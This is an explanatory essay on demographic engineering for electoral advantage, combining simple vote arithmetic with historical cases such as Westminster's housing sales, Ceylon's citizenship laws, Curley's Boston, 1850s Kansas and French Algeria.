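# Demographic engineering for electoral advantage: settlers, mass naturalization and the prospect of digital voters

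## What is demographic engineering, and how can it change an election?

Demographic engineering is deliberate state action to change the relative size of population groups in a territory. Governments have settled people in contested regions, granted citizenship to chosen foreigners, pressed unwanted residents to leave, and taken citizenship away from others. Where rulers have to win votes, any of these acts can change who holds office, and in a close contest a small change in the electorate can be enough. In 1987 the leaders of one London council made a plan to gain 2,200 extra supporters in eight wards.

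Group size matters for more than elections. Bookman, in *Demographic engineering and the struggle for power*, describes a "war of numbers" between ethnic groups, in which the larger group gets more representatives, better access to the civil service, the army and the police, and more say over scarce resources. In Routledge's *Demographic Engineering*, Paul Morland argues that group size matters more in conflict as democracy spreads. When every adult has one vote, a group can use its size to claim the right to govern.

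No AI system can vote today, but some writers ask what would happen if digital minds could vote and people could make them in large numbers with enough compute (the hardware and running time that AI systems need). A digital mind here means a mind that runs on computers, whether an AI system or an emulated human brain, and that might have moral status.

### The four tools

Scholars use the term "demographic engineering" to describe more than attempts to change elections. Bookman includes census manipulation and policies to raise one group's birth rate, and she cites a list of methods for India that ranges from religious conversion to genocide. According to a summary on Podcast Addict, Morland distinguishes "hard" engineering, which creates, moves or destroys people, from "soft" engineering, which moves the boundaries of a state or an identity around them. Many of these methods are too slow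 or too indirect to help a politician win an upcoming election. A child takes about eighteen years to become a voter, and a doctored census adds no names to the electoral roll, the official list of people entitled to vote. Four tools, however, can work within a few years.

Officials can change an electorate by moving people into an area. Settlers are people who move to a territory to stay, with the backing of a state that claims or controls it. The earlier inhabitants are the people who lived there before that settlement, and their descendants. The same method can be used within a single city, with people who are already citizens. Westminster's council tried to bring home-buyers into marginal wards by selling public housing there, a policy examined in *Magill v. Porter* (2001), a judgment of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. British newspapers called this gerrymandering, but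 that term means redrawing electoral boundaries, whereas the councillors tried to change who lived within the existing ones.

**Granting citizenship.** Naturalization is the grant of citizenship to a foreigner after birth. It can give people the right to vote without anyone having to move. Political naturalization, which Bahrainis call *tajnis*, is the naturalization of people chosen for their expected loyalty.

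**Driving people out.** A ruler can also gain by getting opposing voters to leave. Glaeser and Shleifer (2002), in *The Curley Effect*, use the example of James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston. He redistributed money wastefully to his poor Irish constituents and used inflammatory rhetoric, and richer citizens left. Boston stagnated, but Curley kept winning elections. In their model, a mayor can benefit from his city's decline, contrary to the usual view of politics, because the voters most likely to punish him for it have left.

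**Removing citizenship.** Denaturalization takes citizenship from someone who holds it. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, achieved much the same result in 1948 and 1949 by withholding a new citizenship. At independence, people's only legal status was as British subjects. As Ganeshathasan and Welikala (2017) explain in *Report on Citizenship Law*, parliament then created Ceylon citizenship and gave it by descent to people born on the island only if their father, or both their paternal grandfather and great-grandfather, had also been born there. Most Tamils of recent Indian origin, whose families had come to work on plantations, could not meet or could not prove that condition. A further act limited the right to vote (the franchise) to citizens.

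Weerawardena (1953), in *The Minorities and the Citizenship Act*, stressed that these people had already been voting. By his count, they lost seven seats in parliament through the change. Ceylon gave each province seats according to its population and area, so the plantation districts kept their seats after most of their voters had lost the vote. A small number of traders, merchants and their employees now chose the member there, and Weerawardena called these districts "rotten boroughs". Taking the vote from one group had made the votes of those who stayed on the roll worth more. Such large differences between districts in the number of voters per seat are called malapportionment.

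### From a newcomer to a changed result

A government's decision has to pass through six steps before it changes who wins an election. A person has to arrive (or, in the case of a digital mind, someone has to create it), acquire a legal status that includes the right to vote, get onto the electoral roll, live in a district where the vote matters, turn out, and vote for the party the government favors.

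Take an invented district where the opposition won the last election by 5,100 votes to 4,900. The government plans to settle 1,000 adults there.

| Step | Left of the 1,000 | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 900 come and stay | The jobs end and the settlers go home |
| Legal status | 720 hold citizenship | Officials work too slowly, or a court stops them |
| Enrolment | 600 are on the roll | The settlers miss the deadline |
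| Placement | 500 live in the district | The new houses lie across the boundary, in a seat the government already holds |
| Turnout | 350 vote | The settlers take no interest in local politics |
| Choice | 280 back the government, 70 the opposition | The settlers dislike the party that brought them |

If nobody else changes their vote, the government wins by 5,180 to 5,170. The 1,000 settlers have shifted the margin by 210 votes. The opposition would have held the seat if ten of the 280 newcomers who voted for the government had switched sides, or if 60 of the 600 had missed the deadline and the later steps had kept the same proportions. The last step differs from the others because a newcomer who votes for the opposition cancels one who votes for the government. The loyalty rate is the share of newly enfranchised people casting a vote who choose the side that admitted them. It is 80 per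 cent in this example. At 50 per cent the scheme gains the government nothing, however many people arrive, and below that it helps the opposition.

Adding voters works only if every step succeeds, so blocking any one step is enough to remove them, and enrolment is often the easiest to block. Devaraj (2023), in *Tamils of Recent Indian Origin and Citizenship*, gives the registration figures for Ceylon's Indian Tamils before independence: 100,000 voters in 1931, 145,000 in 1936 and 225,000 in 1940. Sinhalese leaders objected to the rise. For the 1941 registration, the authorities required people from the plantations to attend a personal interview. Many never heard of the rule, and the number fell to 168,000. About a quarter of the voters had dropped off the roll, although nobody had deported them and no law had changed their status. (Devaraj is a former minister from the plantation workers'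 party, so he has a stake in this account.) A government or a treaty can also exclude newcomers openly at this step with a restricted electorate, a roll that leaves out some resident citizens, usually those who arrived after a set date.

The step planners most often take for granted is which party people will vote for. Westminster's leaders believed that homeowners were more likely to vote Conservative. Elsewhere the guess is usually based on ethnicity, which makes it open to a criticism of the whole concept of demographic engineering. Bertaux (2013), in *Demographic Knowledge, 'Race Suicide' and the Making of Racial Jews*, objects that writers on the subject treat populations as natural blocs that exist before politics and struggle with one another, and treat the state as merely the instrument of one bloc. The concept came from demographers who wanted to found a field of "political demography",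 and in her view it obscures differences of class and gender within each group and puts the slave trade, forced assimilation and genocide on the same level.

She is right that a group's votes need an explanation, and Ceylon is a good example. Weerawardena argued that the Indian Tamils voted as a bloc partly because of their common origin, but also because most of them were estate workers whose shared interests set them against the government of the day. He thought the citizenship laws hit a social class even more than a minority. If he was right, a policy that sorted people by ancestry worked at the polls because ancestry and class happened to coincide on the plantations, which they might not do elsewhere or in a later generation. The objection is weaker against the narrower use of "demographic engineering" for a state's deliberate acts, because states do sort people into groups and act on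 those categories, whether or not the groups are as cohesive as officials suppose.

### Elections, territory and labour

A government that moves people or grants citizenship may want to win an election, hold territory against a rival state or a secessionist movement, or recruit workers or soldiers. Writers often conflate these aims, partly because the same migrants can serve all of them, but the aims lead governments to different choices.

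A state that fears a hostile neighbour has reason to put settlers where the border is easiest to cross, among people who share an ethnicity with the neighbour's rulers, and to begin when relations worsen. China settled Han migrants in Xinjiang, where there was no competitive election to win. Thailand confined its resettlement of Thai Buddhists in Malay areas to its four southernmost provinces. A party that fears defeat would instead choose marginal districts and plan around the date the electoral roll closes. Employers want people where the work is and may prefer that they never vote. A state may recruit foreign soldiers and police because they have no ties to the local opposition, and may then reward their service with citizenship, which is one reason the motives in Bahrain are hard to separate.

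The plantation Tamils show that migration can affect elections even when it was not organized for that purpose. Planters recruited their forebears from South India from the mid-nineteenth century to work on British Ceylon's coffee, tea and rubber estates. This had little effect on elections for decades because few people of any kind could vote. By Devaraj's figures, the estate population had a little over 12,000 of some 200,000 votes in the years before 1931. When Britain then introduced universal adult suffrage, the number of Indian Tamil voters rose about eightfold, and Sinhalese politicians in the hill country began to worry about losing seats.

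The aims of holding land and winning elections can merge when a territory is due to vote on independence, because the vote then decides who holds the land. The distinction still matters for judging whether a policy worked. A settlement programme meant to secure a border has succeeded if it does so, even if the settlers never change the result in any seat.

### Evidence of an electoral aim

Documents are the best evidence of demographic engineering. The next best signs are that the population change came before a vote, that people were selected by group, and that they were placed by district. The Westminster case is unusual because it has all four kinds of evidence.

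In May 1986 the Conservative majority on the 60-member council fell from 26 to 4. The council's leader, Shirley Porter, and her committee chairmen then picked the eight most marginal wards and set a target for additional Conservative voters in each. The House of Lords recorded that "new residents" in the council's papers was in many instances a euphemism for potential Conservative voters. One internal paper defined gentrification as "ensuring that the right people live in the right areas". To reach their targets, the leaders expanded an old policy of selling council flats as they fell vacant instead of letting them again. The policy had produced 10 to 20 sales a year, and they now wanted 250 a year in the marginal wards alone. When a barrister advised that they could not lawfully target those wards, they raised the city-wide sales target so that the wards would still produce 250 sales a year.

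The housing committee then designated for sale 74 per cent of the eligible homes in the eight wards and 28 per cent in the others. Porter wrote that the housing had to be available by October 1989, the qualifying date for the 1990 electoral roll. Officials later looked for another reason for choosing those eight wards and found none.

The law lords restored a surcharge against Porter and her deputy, which The Independent's *Porter is ordered to repay £26.5m in votes scandal* reported as £26.5m. Lord Bingham called the policy "a deliberate, blatant and dishonest misuse of public power", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case*. Councillors may hope that a good housing policy will earn them votes, but they may not use a housing power for the purpose of gaining votes. Because the case depended on that purpose, the judges did not need to show that the sales had changed the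 result in any seat.

The case of Ceylon is less well documented, and the motives are less clear. The timing suggests an electoral aim. By Devaraj's account, the plantation vote had helped left-wing candidates to fourteen seats in 1947, the citizenship laws followed within two years, and the government refused to keep the old roll in use while people applied to register as citizens. A separate act of 1949 opened a route to citizenship through long residence. Some 237,000 applications covered about 824,000 people, yet by November 1964, as Ganeshathasan and Welikala report, the authorities had admitted only around 140,000. Devaraj also repeats a second-hand remark from a parliamentary debate that the first prime minister, D. S. Senanayake, had wanted no more than 50,000 admitted. Other motives he names are fear of India and a worry, which he thinks partly justified, that Sinhalese villagers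 in the hill country would lose their own representation. Electoral advantage looks very likely to have been one aim among several.

Courts may decline to examine a government's motives. In *Mudanayake v. Sivagnanasunderam* (1951), the Supreme Court of Ceylon upheld the country's citizenship and election laws against a constitutional ban on discrimination between communities. The judges reasoned that because the wording was neutral and clear, its practical effect and the motive behind it were irrelevant. The contrast with Westminster arises partly because a local council has only the powers that a statute gives it, for the purposes of that statute, whereas Ceylon's parliament was making the law itself. The judgment settles whether the laws were valid, but not the historical question of what the government wanted.

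Boston is the hardest of these cases to judge. Curley's policies, the departure of richer residents and his victories fit Glaeser and Shleifer's account, but they would also fit a mayor who wanted to help poor Irish voters and did not much mind who left. Such a pattern can show that a politician gained from a change in the electorate, but showing that he sought the change requires more evidence, such as a memo, a deadline, or a map with eight wards marked on it.

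## How many new voters does it take, and when does it pay a ruler?

The number depends on how far the government is behind, how many of the newcomers vote, and how loyal they are. Suppose existing voters cast *N* votes and give the government a share *s* of them, less than one half. The government then trails by *N*(1 − 2*s*) votes. Let *t* be the turnout among newcomers on the electoral roll, and *l* their loyalty rate. If 100 of them vote and *l* is 0.9, the government gets 90 votes and the opposition 10, a net gain of 80. Each enrolled newcomer therefore improves the government's margin by *t*(2*l* − 1) votes on average. To win, the government needs the number of newcomers to exceed

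*N*(1 − 2*s*) / (*t*(2*l* − 1)).

The formula applies only when *l* is above one half. Suppose the government wins 45 per cent of 100,000 existing votes, which leaves a gap of 10,000 votes, and turnout among the newcomers is 80 per cent.

| Loyalty rate | Net votes from 100 enrolled newcomers | Newcomers needed (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64 | 15,625 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 20,833 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 31,250 |
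| 0.6 | 16 | 62,500 |

When the loyalty rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the number of new voters needed quadruples, because it depends on how far the rate is above one half. Officials have to guess the rate before they admit anyone. A government that enrols 20,000 people and assumes a rate of 0.9 expects to win by 2,800 votes, but it loses by 400 if the true rate is 0.8.

The formula counts only newcomers who are registered to vote in the right place. If half drop out before registering, as in the invented district of 1,000 settlers, the government has to start with twice as many. The formula also assumes that earlier inhabitants keep voting as before. If 1,000 of them switch to the opposition in protest, the gap grows by 2,000 votes, and even at a loyalty rate of 0.9 the government needs another 3,125 newcomers to close it.

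### Where the newcomers live

These figures are for a single contest, such as a referendum. In a parliament elected by district, the number can be far smaller. If the same 100,000 votes are divided equally among ten districts, the government might win four with 55 per cent, lose two by 48 to 52, and take only 33.5 per cent in each of the other four. It would then have 45 per cent of all votes and four seats. It trails by 400 votes in each of the two close districts, so at a turnout of 0.8 and a loyalty rate of 0.9 it needs just over 625 newcomers to win each seat. About 1,250 newcomers, less than a tenth of the number it would need to win a referendum, would give it six of the ten seats. The same 1,250 people spread evenly over the ten districts would change no result.

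Westminster's plan followed this reasoning. It aimed for 2,200 extra supporters across eight wards, an average of 275 per ward. A government that also draws the districts, as Bahrain's does, can move the boundary to the newcomers instead.

*Voter Buying* (Hidalgo and Nichter, 2015) describes how politicians in small Brazilian towns reward outsiders who don't move there for transferring their voter registration to the town and voting in its elections. Small electorates make this worthwhile. In the 2012 mayoral elections, the median gap between the top two candidates was 652 votes in municipalities with fewer than 100,000 people and 29,296 in larger ones.

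Nobody records such transfers as fraud when they happen, so Hidalgo and Nichter studied what happened when officials reversed them. In 2007 and 2008 Brazil's electoral authorities made all voters in certain municipalities register again. They mainly chose places where the electoral roll exceeded 80 per cent of the population, so the study could compare municipalities just above and just below that line. These audits cut the roll by about 12 per cent of the population, or some 1,900 voters in a typical municipality, and a sitting mayor's chance of re-election fell from 53 to 35 per cent. Where few voters had recently transferred in, the audits had no clear effect on re-election. This is good but indirect evidence that imported voters had been keeping mayors in office, and it applies best to municipalities close to the 80 per cent line.

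*Making Outsiders' Votes Count* (Fukumoto and Horiuchi 2011) found a similar pattern in Japan. Just before April 2003, more new residents registered in municipalities with an election that month than in those without one, and the difference was large enough to decide a close race. Importing voters costs more than stuffing ballot boxes, as MIT News noted in its report on the Brazilian research, and settlers cost even more because they need housing and a living.

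### Adding, removing and converting voters

A government can also close a gap in votes by removing opponents or converting them. If it trails by 45,000 votes to 55,000, it draws level by adding 10,000 supporters, removing 10,000 opponents or converting 5,000, because each convert adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2014), in *Varieties of Clientelism*, use this difference to explain how party machines spend money on elections. In their example, a machine has $100 to pay people to switch sides, turn out or stay at home, and their prices differ. To get the most net votes per dollar, it will pay up to twice as much for a switch as for anything else, and it ends up using a mixture of methods.

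By that measure, a newcomer is worth less than a convert in a single election. At a turnout of 0.8 and a loyalty rate of 0.9, one convert is worth just over three enrolled newcomers, so a newcomer would have to cost less than a third as much as a conversion to be better value. At a loyalty rate of 0.6, one convert is worth more than twelve newcomers. But a party that buys a vote usually has to buy it again at the next election, and with a secret ballot it cannot check how the person voted. A settler may stay for decades. Over five elections, a newcomer whose loyalty rate stayed at 0.9 would be worth up to 1.6 times the price of a single conversion. A party can also recruit outsiders who already favour it and so have no reason to vote against it in secret.

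When the rules demand more than a simple majority, a government needs to remove fewer opponents than it would need to add supporters. To reach two thirds of the vote, the government with 45,000 votes out of 100,000 would have to add 65,000 supporters or remove 32,500 opponents.

### The Curley effect

Few elected leaders can expel citizens, but they can make a city unpleasant to live in. Glaeser and Shleifer published their model of this strategy in full in 2005. Their imaginary city has two groups of voters. The leader belongs to one, taxes each member of the other, and hands the proceeds to his own group, less whatever is wasted on the way. (The "tax" can equally be worse public services.) People move in or out until life in the city is as good for them as life elsewhere. Voters care about the leader's group and about his past policies, and they also have personal likes and dislikes. The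 leader wants the largest share of the vote he can expect. The symbols are these:

- π is the number of rival-group voters for each voter in the leader's own group. π′ is the change in that ratio per unit of tax when the tax is first introduced, and it is negative because rivals leave.
- v₀ is the strength of group voting: how much a voter prefers a leader from his own group to one from the other, whatever their policies.
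- v₁′ is how strongly a voter's support responds to the first unit of money gained or lost.
- τ is the share of the tax that reaches the leader's group, so 1 − τ is the share wasted.
- p is the probability that the next challenger comes from the leader's own group.

Suppose personal tastes are uniformly distributed, meaning that every degree of liking or dislike for the leader, within fixed limits, is equally common. A small tax then raises his expected vote share if

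−π′v₀ / (π(1 + π)) > (1 − τ)v₁′ / (2(1 − p)).

The left side reflects what the ruler gains as the electorate changes, and the right side what he loses among those who stay. The tax loses him support in one group and wins him support in the other, but because of waste he wins less than he loses. If nothing were wasted, the right side would be zero and any departure of rivals would help him.

In an invented example, the two groups are equal in size, 40 per cent of the tax is wasted, and every challenger comes from the rival group. Setting v₁′ at 1 means that v₀ is measured in units of tax. If the first unit of tax lowers the ratio of rivals to supporters from 1 to 0.9, the policy benefits the leader only when v₀ is above 4. That threshold falls to 2 if rivals leave twice as readily, or if the waste is halved instead. If the only change is that half of all challengers come from the leader's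 own group, the threshold rises to 8, because group loyalty doesn't help the leader against a challenger from the same group.

When people vote strongly by group, the tax is attractive because each person who leaves is more likely to have been an opponent. The easier it is to leave, the worse Glaeser and Shleifer's mayor governs, because he taxes these people in order to drive them out. Economists in the tradition of Charles Tiebout argue instead that easy exit keeps local government honest, because a mayor who overtaxes people loses his tax base.

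They also argue that only a leader who expects a long future in office can benefit from driving opponents out with a tax. People take years to sell up and leave, so a mayor about to retire would bear the anger over the tax without ever facing the friendlier electorate. This reverses the usual view that a ruler who expects to stay for decades will look after his economy. This part of the argument is informal, because the equations contain no time variable.

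The favoured group may not gain anything. In the model, the two groups' work is complementary, so when the others leave, wages in the leader's group can fall by more than the money he hands out. He persists because he cares about holding office and not about governing a rich city. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that real politicians usually care about both, which weakens the effect.

### Boston, Detroit and Zimbabwe

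In Boston, Curley built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish wards while the docks and the cobbles of Beacon Hill decayed. He cut the pay of senior police officers and school doctors, but not of school custodians, and gave patrolmen a raise. He called the Anglo-Saxon "a joke". Between 1910 and 1950 the city's population grew by 19.5 per cent, while that of Massachusetts grew by 39.3 per cent, and by 1950 the Brahmins, the old Protestant elite, had gone. But people were moving to the suburbs anyway, helped by the streetcar and then the automobile, and Boston covered only 48 square miles, so a short move could take them outside the city.

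Curley's election results are a further difficulty. He won the mayoralty four times, but by Glaeser and Shleifer's chronology he lost it six times, and five of those defeats came in 1937 or later, when the electorate should have suited him best. The model offers a possible explanation. No Brahmin won after 1925, so the men who beat Curley from 1937 on were not from the group he had attacked. As a leader's own group takes over a city, more of his challengers are likely to come from it, and his advantage shrinks. Glaeser and Shleifer say letting p depend on the make-up of the electorate gave them similar results, but Curley's later career suggests the reward may not last.

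Coleman Young, Detroit's first Black mayor, won in 1973 by four percentage points, with over 90 per cent of Black voters supporting him and over 90 per cent of white voters opposing him. The Black share of the population rose from 43.7 per cent in 1970 to 75.7 per cent in 1990, and his later victories were all by wider margins. Young cut the police force by a fifth in 1976, and refuse collection fell by half in his early years. Between 1970 and 1990, the city's population fell from 1.51 million to 1.03 million, and the share of households in poverty rose from 18.6 to 29.8 per cent.

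The evidence that Young wanted white residents to leave is thin. He always said he favoured integration, and much of the testimony against him comes from hostile columnists and a suburban prosecutor. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that they cannot be sure of his purpose, and that suburban growth, the decline of the car industry and racism towards Young also mattered. White residents were leaving northern American cities in large numbers decades before he took office.

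Detroit was also not typical of cities with Black mayors. Hopkins and McCabe (2012), in *After It's Too Late*, examined 108 Black mayors and found that their arrival made little difference in most policy areas. *Black Mayors and Black Communities*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that business activity in mostly Black areas grew after a city first elected a Black mayor. Group voting can also weaken. Hajnal (2001), in *White Residents, Black Incumbents, and a Declining Racial Divide*, found that white Democrats and independents grew less hostile after living under a Black mayor, though white Republicans hardly changed. The model treats v₀ as a fixed taste, but if a leader waited, some of his opponents might come to support him without any tax.

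Robert Mugabe left the clearest evidence of intent. In 1985 he said that whites who did not accept African rule would have to "find a new home". After he lost a referendum on a new constitution in 2000, armed groups, some directed by officials of his party, seized about 1,500 white-owned farms. Thousands of whites fled, and Mugabe offered to help by "showing them the exit".

In Zimbabwe, the departures themselves may not have moved many votes. Whites were a small minority, and the opposition party that threatened Mugabe had Black leaders and a base in the trade unions. Mugabe complained that white farmers had mobilized their farm workers against him. If they had, the seizures helped him more by breaking up the opposition's organization and frightening Black voters than by removing white ones. The Curley model explains only part of this use of force to win elections.

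Glaeser and Shleifer also ask why the mayors of New York and Chicago did not do the same. New York covered 303 square miles, so driving people beyond its limits was much harder. Harold Washington, Chicago's first Black mayor, was 60 when he was elected and had little time to benefit. They call these explanations conjectural, which is fair because the cases are few and were chosen because they fit the theory or conspicuously do not.

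### A test in France, and some restraints

*Do elections affect immigration?* (Schmutz and Verdugo, 2023) offers a better test by comparing French towns where the left narrowly won the mayoralty with towns where it narrowly lost, using elections from 1983 to 2014. Where the left won, the immigrant share of the population rose by 1.5 percentage points more within six years and 3 points more within twelve. About half the difference came through public housing, which mayors can build and help to allocate. Immigrants in France vote heavily for the left. In towns that already had many immigrants, a narrow left-wing win was followed by an advantage of about 10 points at the next election, though the estimate is imprecise.

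The newcomers' own votes can explain only part of that. The extra immigrants came from outside Europe, and half of that group could not vote, so an increase of 1.5 points means fewer than one new voter per hundred residents. Schmutz and Verdugo therefore extend the Curley model to existing voters. An immigrant-friendly policy may attract left-leaning natives who are content to have immigrant neighbours, while others move away. If this is right, newcomers can shift an election before they can vote. But the data cannot separate this effect from others, such as a mayor's supporters turning out in greater numbers because they like the policy.

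To restrain such leaders, Glaeser and Shleifer look mainly to institutions that give extra weight to property owners, such as unlimited campaign contributions and checks by less populist branches of government. They admit that many such devices harm society. One obvious harm is that they also tilt elections, in favour of people with money. Term limits are a less partisan restraint, which works by shortening the period in which a leader can benefit from an exodus. The last Brahmin mayor won in 1925, when the law barred Curley from standing again. However, a party could still benefit after its mayor leaves office.

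Finally, they suggest letting a wider electorate decide, as when voters across Massachusetts abolished rent control in a referendum. A mayor can push opponents over the city line, but they can still vote in the state. A wider electorate could not have restrained Mugabe, because the people he drove out had left the country.

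## How did settlers gain control of elections in Kansas and Algeria?

Free-state settlers won Kansas because more of them came and stayed. European settlers in French Algeria made up at most about a seventh of the population, but they kept control for most of a century by deciding who could vote.

### The race to settle Kansas

Congress barred slavery from the region in the Missouri Compromise of 1820, but the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 lifted the ban and let settlers decide whether to allow it. The Democratic Party's 1856 platform, quoted in Cutler's *History of the State of Kansas*, defended the right of new states to organize themselves "with or without slavery as they please".

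The outcome then depended on who counted as a voter. According to the definition used by officials who took a census of Kansas early in 1855, reproduced by USGenWeb, a voter had to be free, "of white blood", at least 21, a citizen or a sworn applicant for citizenship, and resident in the territory with a genuine intention of making it his home. This excluded women, Black people and the Native nations who already lived there. The definition set no minimum period of residence, so a man who had arrived the day before could vote if he meant to stay, and election judges had no good way to check his intentions. Whichever side could send more men would decide the future of slavery in Kansas. Private groups sent most of them, so the case is not demographic engineering in the strict sense of state action, although Congress had set the terms of the contest.

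The best-known organization sending settlers to Kansas was the New England Emigrant Aid Company, conceived by Eli Thayer of Massachusetts. Its backers hoped to raise $5,000,000, send 20,000 settlers, and then start again in another territory once Kansas had become a free state (Kansas Historical Society, *New England Emigrant Aid Company Papers*). Thayer also hoped the settlers would carry New England's free labour, schools and religion to the West (Buchkoski 2024, *Imagining a Northern Kansas*). The company arranged cheap fares and guided groups, built mills and hotels to attract other migrants, and expected to profit as land values rose. Its secretary wrote in an 1855 pamphlet that emigrants did not have to vote against slavery, though the company assumed they would (Kansas Historical Society).

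The company fell far short of its plan. Johnson (1932), in *The Emigrant Aid Company in Kansas*, found that the company raised less than $140,000 and probably sent fewer than 2,000 people, perhaps a third of whom went home again. Those who stayed were little more than 1% of the roughly 107,000 people living in Kansas by 1860. Johnson agrees with earlier studies that the company played at best a minor part in populating the territory, but he thinks it mattered in other ways. About 1,250 of its emigrants went in the first year, when Kansas had few settlers. They founded or helped to found the main free-state towns, Lawrence, Topeka and Osawatomie, and the company supplied about half the mills that settlers could use. When Kansas became a state, its first governor, one of its first two senators and its first congressman had all been company agents.

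The company had less money than its publicity suggested. Newspapers spread the figures of $5,000,000 and 20,000 settlers, and the *New York Times* carried a tale that the company was setting up a shipping line to bring people from Europe. Missourians, whose state allowed slavery and bordered Kansas, accused the company of importing voters. Some historians have argued that the company did the free-state cause more harm than good. Missourians who believed the stories had a reason to act before the northerners arrived, and they had only a short trip to a Kansas polling place.

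### The election of March 1855

On 30 March 1855 Kansas elected its first legislature. Thousands of Missourians crossed the border, voted for pro-slavery candidates and went home. A congressional committee later examined the polling records and heard witnesses. Cutler prints the count for each precinct, and a few of these counts show the scale of the Missourians' voting.

| Precinct | Eligible voters in the census | Ballots cast | Lawful votes, by the committee's count |
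|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | 369 | 1,034 | 232 |
| Leavenworth | 385 | 964 | 150 |
| Bloomington | 199 | 341 | 30 |
| Marysville | 24 | 328 | 7 |
| All of Kansas | 2,905 | 6,307 | 1,410 |

The committee counted 4,908 unlawful votes, about 78 per cent of the total. (Its counts of lawful and unlawful votes add up to 11 more than the number of ballots.) Pro-slavery candidates received 5,427 votes and free-state candidates 791. The census figure is slightly too low for election day, because settlers kept arriving in March, but a few weeks of migration cannot explain 300 extra voters at Marysville. Few people at the time denied what had happened. A Missouri newspaper, the *Platte Argus*, wrote that Missourians "have conquered Kansas". When another Missouri paper mildly objected, a mob destroyed its press.

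It is less clear whether the pro-slavery side would have won a clean election. The committee thought that the actual settlers would have elected seven free-state members, a majority, to the council, the upper house. Stephens, in *Speech of Hon. Alexander H. Stephens, of Georgia*, answered with the committee's own documents. He counted the voters on the census roll name by name and found 1,670 from the southern states, 1,018 from the North and 217 from abroad.

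This is a serious objection, but it assumes that a man's birthplace or last address determined his vote. If every northerner and foreigner had voted free-state, the free-state side would have needed the votes of 218 of the 1,670 southerners, or 13 per cent, for a majority. Many southern migrants were small farmers who owned no slaves and did not want to compete with slave labour.

The Missourians certainly determined the size of the victory, but even the lawful votes don't show whether they changed which side won. At Lawrence, free-state candidates received 253 votes, but the committee accepted only 232 votes there in total, so at least 21 free-state votes must have been unlawful too. Free-state candidates therefore received at most 770 of the 1,410 lawful votes overall, or 55 per cent. However, more than half of the eligible residents cast no lawful vote, and crowds had driven free-state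 men from the polls in many places.

### Rival governments

Andrew Reeder, the territorial governor, set aside the returns from several districts. At Lawrence, for example, someone had struck the words "lawful resident voters" from the official form, according to his rulings on KSGenWeb. He ordered new elections for May. Pro-slavery voters ignored them except at Leavenworth, which Missourians overran again. They trusted the legislature to seat the men who had won in March, and it did.

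Free-state settlers refused to recognize this legislature. They wrote their own constitution at Topeka, approved it in December 1855, and asked Congress to admit Kansas as a free state. Kansas now had two governments, and each called the other illegal. Reeder and John Whitfield both claimed to be the territory's delegate to Congress.

The congressional committee, made up of two opponents of slavery's expansion and one pro-slavery Democrat, split along those lines in July 1856. The majority reported that an "organized invasion" from Missouri had carried every election held under the territory's laws, and that the legislature's acts were void. The Democrat, Mordecai Oliver, replied that the legislature was lawful and its acts valid, though he gave no rival count of the votes in his summary. The House of Representatives voted 99 to 97 to admit Kansas under the Topeka constitution, but the Senate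 refused. The House also removed Whitfield from his seat but did not give it to Reeder. Meanwhile, armed bands from both sides were fighting in the territory.

The committee's majority thought a fair election would need a new census, a stricter election law, impartial judges, and federal troops at every polling place. The elections of October 1857 showed that troops and judges would not have been enough, because fraud no longer required anyone to cross the border. House Divided's *Important from Kansas* gives territorial officials' published reasons for rejecting the returns from three widely separated precincts. The returns were in the same handwriting, and none of the supposed voters had chosen a county officer. The officials concluded that the papers were fakes and said they were not judging anybody's right to vote. This decision and an earlier one like it gave the free-state party control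 of the legislature.

A pro-slavery convention at Lecompton had drafted a state constitution. In December 1857 it let voters choose between a version with slavery and one without, but the second still protected slaveholders' rights to the slaves already in Kansas, and nobody could vote to reject the whole document. Free-state voters stayed away, and the version with slavery won by some 6,200 votes to fewer than 600, helped by many fraudulent ballots. The new legislature held its own vote on 4 January 1858, in which people could reject the constitution outright. More than 10,000 did so and fewer than 200 supported it, because this time pro-slavery voters stayed away.

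Both of those results came from boycotted elections, so neither measured opinion well. President Buchanan still urged Congress to accept the Lecompton constitution. The House refused, and Congress sent the question back to Kansas tied to a land grant. In August 1858, with both sides taking part, voters rejected the offer by about six to one. Kansas entered the Union as a free state in January 1861, after senators from several southern states had left Washington.

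Settlement explains the final result in Kansas, although fraud produced the 1855 legislature and the trouble that followed. About 4,900 unlawful votes were enough to outnumber an electorate of 2,905 in 1855, but that many could not have closed the margin of more than 9,000 in August 1858. The Missourians would also have had to return for every election, whereas the farmers from Ohio, Indiana and Illinois already lived in Kansas. Slaveholders had reason not to settle there, because they could lose the slaves they brought if Kansas voted against slavery.

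### How France enlarged the settler electorate

French troops took Algiers in 1830, and France annexed Algeria in 1834. Its Muslim and Jewish inhabitants became French nationals without the rights of citizens. *Le statut des musulmans en Algérie coloniale* (Weil, 2003) traces the rules that followed. A decree of 1865 let Muslims and Jews apply individually for full citizenship, and opened the same procedure to foreigners who had lived in Algeria for three years. Algeria then had about three million Muslims, 250,000 foreigners and 30,000 Jews, and the three groups had almost equal legal standing. Over the next 25 years, France naturalized the two smaller groups collectively, while Muslims still had to apply individually.

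The Crémieux decree of October 1870 made Algeria's Jews citizens collectively, adding about 35,000 people to a French population of roughly 90,000. A provisional government, formed weeks earlier after Prussia defeated Napoleon III, issued the decree, and Weil believes the government wanted loyal citizens in an unstable colony. But some 10,000 Jews had already petitioned for collective naturalization in 1865, and from then until 1869 Algeria's three provincial councils, where settlers and Muslims both sat, asked for it unanimously every year.

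According to Weil, the Jews of Algiers voted as a bloc against the conservative candidate in July 1871, and within two weeks a new government in Paris responded by proposing to repeal the decree. The decree survived in a slightly narrower form until the Vichy government cancelled it in 1940, taking the vote away from Algerian Jews. The French authorities in Algiers restored it in 1943.

Many of Algeria's European settlers came from Spain and Italy, and few of them had applied for French citizenship. France naturalized only 4,428 people in the colony between 1865 and 1881, and the governor feared that foreigners would soon outnumber the French. A law of 1889 made a European child born in Algeria French at birth if one parent had also been born there. A child whose parents were born abroad became French on reaching adulthood, unless he declined within a year. The census of 1891 counted 267,672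 French and 215,793 foreigners. Five years later there were 331,137 French and 211,580 foreigners.

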